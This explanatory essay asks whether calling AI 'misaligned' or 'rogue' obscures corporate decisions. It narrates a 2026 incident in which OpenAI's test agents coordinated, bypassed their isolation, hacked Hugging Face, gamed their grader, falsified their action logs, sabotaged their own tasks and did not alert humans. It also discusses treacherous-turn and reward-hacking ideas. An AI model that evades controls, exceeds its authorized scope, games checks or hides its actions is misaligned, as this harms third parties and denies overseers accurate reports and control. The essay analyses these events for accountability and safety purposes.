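# Does calling AI "misaligned" or "rogue" hide the decisions of the companies that build it?

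## What do "misaligned" and "rogue" mean, and what is in dispute?

Researchers, journalists and officials describe some harmful AI systems as "misaligned" or "rogue". "Misaligned" is a technical term for a system whose behaviour departs from what people intended. "Rogue" is a popular and policy term for a system that seems to act against its makers' wishes or outside their control. Both words make the AI system the subject of the sentence, and since at least 2023 critics have objected that this leaves out the companies that build it.

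The objection became more prominent after July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, towards a goal with little supervision. Many accounts described the agents as escaping or going rogue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, answered that decision-makers at OpenAI had set the agents' goals and guardrails.

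### What the words mean

In its basic sense, misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to work and gives it access to tools and data. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when it tested its own agents.

Definitions of misalignment differ on whose intentions count. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count only the developer's. They say misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include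 even a bias that training left in the model as a kind of instinct.

If a company builds a model that harms people exactly as the company planned, the model is aligned by DeepMind's definition but misaligned by any definition that refers to society's values. Anyone who calls a model misaligned in DeepMind's sense is saying both that the developer did not want the harm and that it failed to build what it intended. The dispute over the word is largely about which of these two claims an audience hears.

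Writers on AI risk usually set misalignment beside three other categories:

- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately brings about with an AI system.
- Accident is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.
- Structural risk is harm from the incentives and competition around AI, which a change in one person's or one system's behaviour would not have prevented.

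Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for the structural category because talk of misuse and accidents tends to stop at the last link in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty system. DeepMind's paper drops "accident" and keeps a "mistakes" category for harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. A diagram in the paper gives each category a main driver: a hostile user for misuse, a hostile AI for misalignment, the complexity of the world for mistakes, and "incentives, culture, etc." for structural risk. The diagram does not list the developer as a driver and mentions it only as the party whose intentions a misaligned system goes against, which is roughly what the critics complain of. But Shah and colleagues sorted the categories by which countermeasures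 work, and those they propose for misalignment, such as better oversight in training and limits on access, are the developer's job.

"Rogue" is a stronger word than "misaligned" because it implies that an AI system defied a rule or a master, while "misaligned" implies only a mismatch, as with a car wheel. In *We're Going Rogue*, an article for the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, Shea traces "rogue" for a violent elephant, whether injured or cut off from its herd, to at least 1835, and "going rogue" to the 1920s. People now use "going rogue" for someone who shows independence or departs from an expected script. Merriam-Webster's entry, *Rogue*, adds rogue cops and rogue states. All of these have left or broken something, whether a herd, the rules of a police force or international law.

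*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It attributes misalignment to human developers' mistakes during training, whereas a rogue AI has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. Usage varies, though. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" by its autonomy and the scale of the harm it could do, without mentioning disobedience.

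If the word does imply defiance, whether it fits depends on what people had told the system. The AI researcher David Krueger, writing in Fortune (2026), described how an agent belonging to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, began deleting her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it continued despite repeated instructions to stop. "Rogue" seems a fair word there. By contrast, the neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that Anthropic's agents in another case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do" (reported in Ahmed, 2026, *‘Going rogue’*). The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) observes that the agents' instructions contained no boundaries that the operators had reliably enforced. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces one agent's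 written reasoning, in which the words "arguably unauthorized" appear shortly before a reminder of the goal.

"Loss of control" is a policy term for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues distinguished such scenarios from existing cases of AI systems behaving in unwanted ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) found definitions ranging from weakened human oversight to scheming by the AI. Agency here means the capacity to choose actions towards a goal, which does not by itself imply consciousness or moral responsibility. Anthropomorphism is describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or motives, and "rogue" comes closer to this than "misaligned" does.

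### The decisions behind an AI system's behaviour

Before an AI system does anything, and while it is doing it, people make a series of decisions. Roughly in order, they are these:

1. Developers choose a training objective and the data. The objective can be a poor stand-in for the real goal: Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, and no better at giving correct answers. Or the system can draw the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
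2. Developers decide which tests to run, and which results would make them stop. Models now often distinguish a test from real use, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.
3. Developers and deployers decide which tools and access to grant. Bengio and colleagues separate access, such as an internet connection, from permissions, such as authority to run code or make payments.
4. Somebody decides what to monitor, and who may halt a run. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
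5. The company decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. It can also put a model to work inside its own walls without any release, the practice that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines. The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only.
6. Managers set a timetable with an eye on rivals. This decision bears on all the others, and when competitors keep cutting precautions to gain an advantage, policy writers call it a race to the bottom.

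A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how easily an account can miss a decision made by a system's developers. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars.

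None of this means that somebody chose the harm. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do. But people do choose the conditions under which it acts, sometimes with a fair idea of what could go wrong. How much blame they deserve for that depends on how one defines "responsible".

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose a dog bites a postman after its owner has left the gate open. The dog and, less directly, the open gate both caused the wound, so both are causally responsible for it. Moral responsibility means being a proper object of blame. Few people would blame the dog as they would blame a person, but they may well blame the owner, especially if the dog had bitten before. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay for the harm or bear a penalty for it. Some legal systems hold the owner liable only if the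 harm was foreseeable, meaning that a careful person would have expected harm of that kind. Others make the owner pay even if he was careful, which lawyers call strict liability.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. By this definition, an owner who has to face a court is accountable even if the court lets him off.

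A sentence with the dog as its subject can make the owner look less or more at fault. "The dog got out" plays down the owner's role, but "That dog is vicious" is very bad for an owner who knew it was.

An employee who makes a mistake is a different case, because people can blame the employee. If a bank clerk sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the clerk answers to a manager, and the bank still has to make good the customer's loss. An AI agent does work like the clerk's, but like the dog, it cannot pay compensation or answer for itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that with ordinary machines, people usually hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. "Misaligned" sounds much like a departure from specification. But the same paper warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may become too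 diffuse to have any force. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

### The dispute, and four claims inside it

Critics argue that "misaligned" and "rogue" present a company's choices as a machine's conduct, so that people ask why the model acted as it did and neglect what the managers decided. Nguyen and colleagues add that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it.

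Defenders of the term reply that "misaligned" means a developer built something other than what it meant to build, so calling an AI misaligned criticizes its developer. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that calling something an "accident" excuses developers. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

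People on both sides tend to conflate several claims. Ahmed, for example, writes that talking about AI systems as if they were people is convenient for technology companies, and that if the public believes agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". The first claim is about who benefits and the second is about what audiences think, and neither establishes the other. The dispute involves four separate claims, any of which could be true while the rest are false.

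One objection is that the words misdescribe events. The evidence on this is the record of each incident, including the agents' instructions, the limits staff had enforced, the alerts staff saw and when they could have stopped the run. A sentence can mislead by being false or by leaving something out. "The agent broke into the server" may be true and still omit who connected the agent to the internet. Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the words are false, since they see no evidence that people could not have controlled the agents. Proof that agents got past clear and well-enforced limits would count against their claim.

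Another claim is that the words themselves lead audiences to shift blame. Only a controlled comparison can settle this, in which people read about the same event in different wording and then assign blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anthropomorphism distorts judgements of responsibility, but also says that controlled and long-term research is still needed to establish how much effect such framing has. Experiments on related questions help less than they seem to. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied how much agency the AI had, which changes the event and not just its description.

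The way a study measures blame matters too. When shares must add up to 100%, any blame given to the AI reduces someone else's share, but people who rate each party separately can blame both the AI and the company in full. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided 100% of the fault among the parties, then did so again without the AI. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, this juror moved its share to the deployer, which raised the deployer's fault to 55% and left the victim's at 10%. If everyone's share had instead grown in proportion, the victim's would have risen to about 12%.

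Testing the claim that law and remedies follow the words requires reading statutes, complaints, judgments and regulators' orders. The claim would gain support if a court reduced a company's liability because its AI had acted "on its own", or if lawmakers placed duties on systems rather than companies. Strict liability should weaken the effect, since a claimant need not prove carelessness. The European Union's strict liability rules for AI products take effect on 9 December 2026. Under negligence law, "rogue" might help a company by suggesting that the AI's behaviour was a surprise, while "misaligned" might hurt it by suggesting a known type of fault. Nguyen and colleagues complain that rogue-agent language has entered public discussion of the American inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in. Those inquiries still target OpenAI, so the language did not prevent them, though it could affect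 their outcome.

The last claim is that companies choose these words to escape blame. It is the hardest to prove because it concerns motive. Internal drafts, advice from lawyers and publicists, or sworn testimony would be direct evidence. A company's habit of writing "the model" for its failures and "we" for its successes would be weaker evidence. A company may benefit from a word without having chosen it for that reason, and people with no company to protect use the same vocabulary. Krueger, who objected to "accident" as an excuse for developers, wrote in March 2026 that "Rogue AI is no longer hypothetical." Either side can cite OpenAI's own account, in which the company describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" but also reports that it ran the tests with reduced safeguards and restarted them after a security incident.

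## How did AI systems come to be described as actors in their own right?

The idea that machines might act against people is much older than today's AI companies. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that many people "flatly contradicted" the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Writers on AI have since disagreed about the roles of people and machines in such a scenario. In some texts people give a machine a bad goal, in others the machine schemes, and several influential texts contain both accounts.

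### Purposes, drives and strategies

Wiener worried most that a machine might work so fast that its owner would learn what it was doing too late to stop it. He warned that people who use such a machine must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want. Since people put the purpose in, a mistake in it is theirs. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that did exactly what its owner asked. The owner could go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

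Both sides of the present dispute can quote Wiener, because the same article also describes machines escaping their makers' control. He rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Programs that learned checkers from the record of past games could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener wrote that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He compared the problem with slavery, in which an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, though nobody can be completely both.

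Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and stop anyone from changing their goals. A system needs no malice to behave this way, because it will get more of almost any task done if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the same goal. He called these tendencies "drives", a word people normally use for hunger or ambition, and wrote that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His argument amounts to advice for the people who would have to counteract them, but he didn't mention those people in that sentence. He did write that the systems "strive", and that a few exceptional ones "want" to change their own goals.

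In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also described AI as capable of strategy. In what he called the "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, "without warning or provocation—it strikes". It might behave well in tests in order to survive and build strength. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure place too much trust in the next system they design.

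In Bostrom's scenario, the AI plans and acts, while the people mostly fail to see what is coming. They still play a part, as industries with vested interests press ahead, scientists have built careers on the work, and researchers let the AI out of its test environment. Some treacherous turns also begin with a badly chosen purpose, as in Wiener's factory. In one, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy plants electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Earlier in the same scenario, a driverless truck crashes, and investigators attribute such incidents to "judgment errors by the controlling AIs". Commentators at first judged the 2018 Uber crash in much the same way.

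### Accidents and the people who design systems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to needless speculation, and they wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning instead. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. Their list of causes begins with the designer, who "may have specified the wrong formal objective function". Alternatively, the designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often, or the objective may be right but the training data too limited or badly chosen.

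"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the designers reward the robot for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase standing in the way. The robot does the damage in both cases, but its designers chose what to reward. The paper considers leaving side effects such as the toppled vase as "the responsibility of each individual designer", but prefers to look for general methods because the same problems recur across very different tasks.

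Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. So one of the plainest accounts of AI harm as the designer's error came largely from inside the companies, which is slight evidence against the idea that companies always prefer to talk about the machine. But the paper treats the designer as an engineer with a specification problem, and leaves out managers, launch dates and competitors.

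Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that talk of misuse leads people to think about changing a malicious individual, and talk of accidents leads them to think about improving the "patience, competence or caution of an engineer". They wanted people to consider the surrounding conditions too. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask "what caused the slope to become so steep" than what set it off. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped cause the war even though the trains ran as intended.

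In this structural account, the subject of the sentence is competition, incentives, or the lack of an institution. That can expose the pressures on a company, but it can also excuse the company, because the argument assumes that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if any single party behaved differently. Rohin Shah, replying to Krueger in 2023, wrote that "structural" suggested to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". The objection that "misaligned" excuses companies therefore applies to some extent to "structural" too.

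### "Rogue AI" as a category

In the spring of 2023, "rogue AI" became the name of a kind of risk. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio thought the simplest way to get one was for a few "genocidal humans" to build it on purpose. An AI that carried out their orders perfectly would still be rogue by his definition, which was based on autonomy and the scale of the harm.

Bengio then turned to cases in which nobody wants the harm. Armed forces, or companies "competing ferociously for market share", may give their systems more autonomy because it makes them stronger. A system pursuing a harmless goal may then adopt a harmful intermediate one, as when an AI asked to fix climate change decides that people are the obstacle. He also treated corporations themselves as an example of misalignment. Society wants useful goods and services from them but can only enforce something closer to "maximize profit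 while respecting laws", and corporations find loopholes or lobby to change the laws.

*AI Safety Newsletter #8*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, summarized the essay under the heading "Yoshua Bengio makes the case for rogue AI". Its one-line version of the concern was that "advanced AI agents could pursue goals in conflict with human values". This fairly summarizes part of the argument, but it leaves out the essay's discussion of genocidal humans and companies fighting for market share.

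Shortly afterwards three researchers at the same organization gave the term a place in a classification. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers by their cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause: somebody means to do harm.
- The AI race has an environmental or structural cause, namely competition among companies and states.
- Organizational risks have an accidental cause, such as a poor safety culture or a leaked model.
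- Rogue AIs have an "internal" cause, which the authors describe as "the inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans".

Hendrycks and colleagues give companies more attention than most earlier texts did, in two of their four categories, but they separate what companies do from what their systems do. If a company in a hurry skips a safety test and its agent then breaks into somebody's server, the hurry belongs under the AI race, the skipped test under organizational risks and the break-in under rogue AIs. Calling the whole event "rogue AI" therefore names only its last step. Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss connections between the categories, and they write that "companies should bear legal liability for the actions of their AIs". However, that demand appears in the chapter on malicious use, and the proposals for rogue AIs in their summary are research directions.

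Like Bengio, they held that an AI could be rogue without disobeying anyone. One of their examples was ChaosGPT, an open-source project that got around GPT-4's safety filters and turned the model into an agent with orders to destroy humanity. The agent researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 diagram of risks, Shah and colleagues wrote "The AI is an adversary" under misalignment. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders plan for an employee they cannot trust. It makes sense as a way of designing monitoring and access controls, but it works less well as a description. The paper's definition of misalignment also covers a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good, and it is odd to call such a model an adversary.

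Allan Dafoe, who had argued for the structural view in 2019, is one of the paper's authors. The paper leaves structural risks out of its scope because they are "much harder for an AI developer to address" and often need new norms or institutions. That is reasonable for a developer writing about its own countermeasures, and the paper does warn of a race to the bottom on safety. But this scope excludes the competitive pressures on DeepMind while still covering AI as an adversary.

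### Counting who causes the risk

These are a handful of texts, and others might tell a different story. The broadest count comes from a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from published frameworks and have kept adding to them. The version of March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team had enough information to code 1,480 of them by cause, with these results:

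| Cause | What the coders counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The source presents the risk as the result of an AI system's own decision or action, such as generating harmful content | 42% |
| Human | The source presents it as the result of people's decisions or actions, such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly | 38% |
| Other | The risk arises from people and AI together, or the source does not make the cause clear | 20% |

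Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it and tried not to add their own interpretation. A warning that models produce racist text counts as a risk caused by AI, while a warning that developers train models on racist text counts as one caused by humans, although the harm to the reader is the same. The 42% therefore measures how people who write about AI risk word their sentences, not how often an AI system, as opposed to a company, is at fault.

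As a measure of wording, the figures only partly support the critics. The AI is the most common subject, but by only four percentage points. A finer breakdown helps the critics more, because the human category covers more than developers. Almost half of the human share, 18% of all risks, concerns deliberate acts after deployment, presumably mostly misuse by users and criminals. Human decisions before deployment, when developers choose the data and the objective, account for between 5% and 7%. The true share for developers is likely to be higher, since some of their other decisions probably sit among the risks that span both periods, but the frameworks do not seem to discuss these decisions at length.

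The labels also tend to leave people out, while the explanations mention them. One of the repository's 24 subcategories is titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but according to its description such behaviours "may be introduced by humans during design and development".

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. This would be sensible if the codes recorded causes, but they record wording, so a regulator who followed the suggestion would be choosing a remedy partly by how someone had phrased a sentence. Slattery and colleagues themselves write that many "AI risks" need human intervention in design, development or governance, and they concede that assigning each risk to a human or an AI source simplifies matters. One person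 coded each risk, consulting the team where needed, and the team has not yet formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

The project applies the same scheme to real incidents. Its incident tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on the press. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then settled their differences, and eight language models classified the same ten. On the causal questions, every model matched the settled answers more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and this agreement shows that models can identify the cause a report gives, not that the report is correct.

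The reviewers were told to use only the evidence in the reports and ignore anything else they knew. If they had seen only the early coverage of the Uber crash, which described a brittle vision system, they would have had good reason to mark the AI as the cause. The tracker therefore partly records how journalists and others describe incidents.

Those descriptions can also feed back into the expert frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks, including one that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. A reporter's choice of grammatical subject could therefore affect MIT's percentages, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

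### "Rogue" in the headlines of 2026

By 2026 writers were using "rogue" for events that had already happened, and its meaning had broadened. In 2023 Bengio had reserved the word for systems that could endanger much of humanity. The email-deleting agent in Krueger's Fortune article falls far short of that threshold, but people call it rogue because it disobeyed.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, many accounts called OpenAI's agents "rogue". Critics of the word, among them Ahmed and Nguyen and colleagues, put it in quotation marks in their titles. A few titles cannot show how often headline writers used the word without quotation marks, or whether their readers took it to mean that nobody at the company was to blame.

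## What happened in the 2026 AI break-ins, and which human decisions led to them?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack and which safeguards it needs.

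Two detailed accounts of the incident came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report alongside its blog post, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

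Under their agreement with OpenAI, the outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or its response. Most of the evidence about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not released its logs.

### Why agents on a test attacked another company

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. They included such programs because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared service they used to install software. On 8 July one agent posted a request for help there, and others soon replied.

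Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's marking program would have accepted it. However, they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the marker would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's version did not include, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about the marking. OpenAI concluded that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

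To learn why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. It classified 97 as interested in the marking program and 21 as interested in helping other agents, and many gave several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

### What the agents did and what people decided

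The agents' actions, roughly in order, were these:

- From mid-May, during training, agents left notes for one another in the shared software service. By late May some were also using it to reach the internet.
- On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the service. By 4 July their heavy use had crashed it.
- From 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, about 1,200 agents used a new message board there. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave senators a figure of about 10,000, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.
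- Agents assigned work to one another, and some agreed to ruin their own chances on the test so that the rest could learn about the marking.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed on the public web. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, which combined stolen access with software flaws that nobody had known about. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories.
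- By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

People at OpenAI had made these decisions:

- They trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Their training process also rewarded some cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place that held the original, copied it and earned the reward.
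- They left off the filters and instructions that restrain the versions customers use, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later found in early experiments that the customer set-up could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.
- They ran all 898 tasks, although no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and they let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.
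- They cut the agents off from the internet but let them use the shared service, which had its own internet connection. Until July they also gave many agents the same login for it.
- They had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they had concentrated these on coding agents and did not run them on this test. OpenAI says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
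- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June on-call staff followed up a security alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July security staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered.
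- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next.

Some of these decisions are easier to defend than others. A company testing how well a model can hack has a reason to switch off the filters that stop it from hacking. ExploitGym's makers did not intend the impossible tasks, and OpenAI could not have repaired flaws that nobody had discovered. Once staff knew what had happened, they told Hugging Face quickly.

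The handling of the warnings looks much worse. Before the tests resumed, people at OpenAI had seen agents contact one another, reach the internet and take over a service. The model that later led the attack had taken part in that takeover. No single group seems to have put this information together. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The attack on Hugging Face also set off no alarm that led anyone at OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI began investigating after the 19 July alert about activity inside its own systems.

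Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond human control. OpenAI's findings about its monitors and its customer set-up mostly support this view, although the company ran those checks afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, warned senators that models already deceive people while pursuing other goals, but he still held the company responsible. "You're building the AI," he told Scientific American. "You have to be able to contain it."

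### The same event told twice

With the agents as the subject, the event might read like this:

AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI found a way to message one another and reach the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, although agents had often written that such actions were outside their task. Some faked parts of the records of their actions, and none of them alerted a human.

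With the company as the subject, it might read like this:

OpenAI gave a hacking test to agents it had trained to be persistent, and left off the safeguards it uses for customers and the monitors that could have caught the agents. It resumed the tests two days after its staff found that agents had taken over one of its services. It then failed to notice its agents attacking Hugging Face for three days, and realized they were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

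Both versions are accurate. The first leaves out the impossible tasks, the missing monitors and the earlier warnings, so a reader could think the agents had escaped from a well-guarded laboratory. The second leaves out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, that their instructions limited how they could solve the tasks, and that some agents refused to join in. It also doesn't explain why a model that had to hack one program would attack a company unconnected to the test. Engineers need to know why, because a similar model might do the same even with better barriers.

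OpenAI's first public statement, quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, presented models as the cause. It described the incident as "driven by a combination of OpenAI models", "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", meaning that the models declined fewer dangerous requests. The sentence doesn't mention that somebody at OpenAI had reduced the refusals, though the company did identify the models as its own and disclose the reduction.

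Not all news organizations followed that pattern. NPR's headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* uses "rogue," the word that critics dislike, but its subject is OpenAI, and "blamed" suggests that the company was making an excuse. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the event "the rogue AI incident" in the text, but "its agents" in the headline makes clear that the agents were OpenAI's.

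### Did the agents only do as they were told?

Some critics go further and say the agents did not disobey anyone. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) wrote that "rogue" implies independently deciding to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI's agents did things that were unexpected but "not restricted". He was writing mainly about other incidents, which OpenAI disclosed that September. A month later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argued that the agents in the Hugging Face case had coordinated "as they were instructed to do". He wrote that either OpenAI had permitted access to the site or its guardrails were not good enough.

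The agents' instructions contradict much of this. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and no person had told them to coordinate on this test. Higgins is right that the guardrails were inadequate, but they were still restrictions.

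Wijk and colleagues do not mention any instruction prohibiting attacks on other companies, but the agents' written reasoning suggests they could tell without one that the attacks were unauthorized. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then went ahead because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

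The model produced a correct statement of the limit and then crossed it, which is hard to explain if there was no limit. Higgins, who holds that AI cannot think for itself, might object that such text proves nothing about what an agent understood, but the argument does not depend on understanding.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their records showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. In at least 96 cases, about 7%, agents falsified the record of an action. These were small and obvious tests, but the agents aimed to use the technique to make a stolen flag look honestly won. Painter told senators that agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. The concealment is strong evidence that they were not only following instructions, since an agent that had done the task as instructed would have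 had nothing to hide from the marker.

It is weaker evidence that the agents were deceiving their makers. Nearly all of the tampering was meant to fool the automated marker, which in OpenAI's version did not check the records. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but they rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. One of the clearest examples of this rarer kind was an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

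These findings may be too favorable to the agents. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read much of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The critics' case is stronger if it concerns training. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate and keep going, and the training had sometimes rewarded it for breaking out of its working environment. The agents disobeyed the test instructions, but their training had encouraged the way they behaved. People chose that training, though they do not seem to have known how much it rewarded cheating until they looked back after the incident.

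Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, adds that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times, so readers should not picture 1,200 separate minds reaching the same decision. This is nearly right, since about 95% of the agents ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, as one would expect if their shared training was the cause. Salvaggio overstates OpenAI's part when he writes that it turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, because the isolation stayed on, though with the gap he describes.

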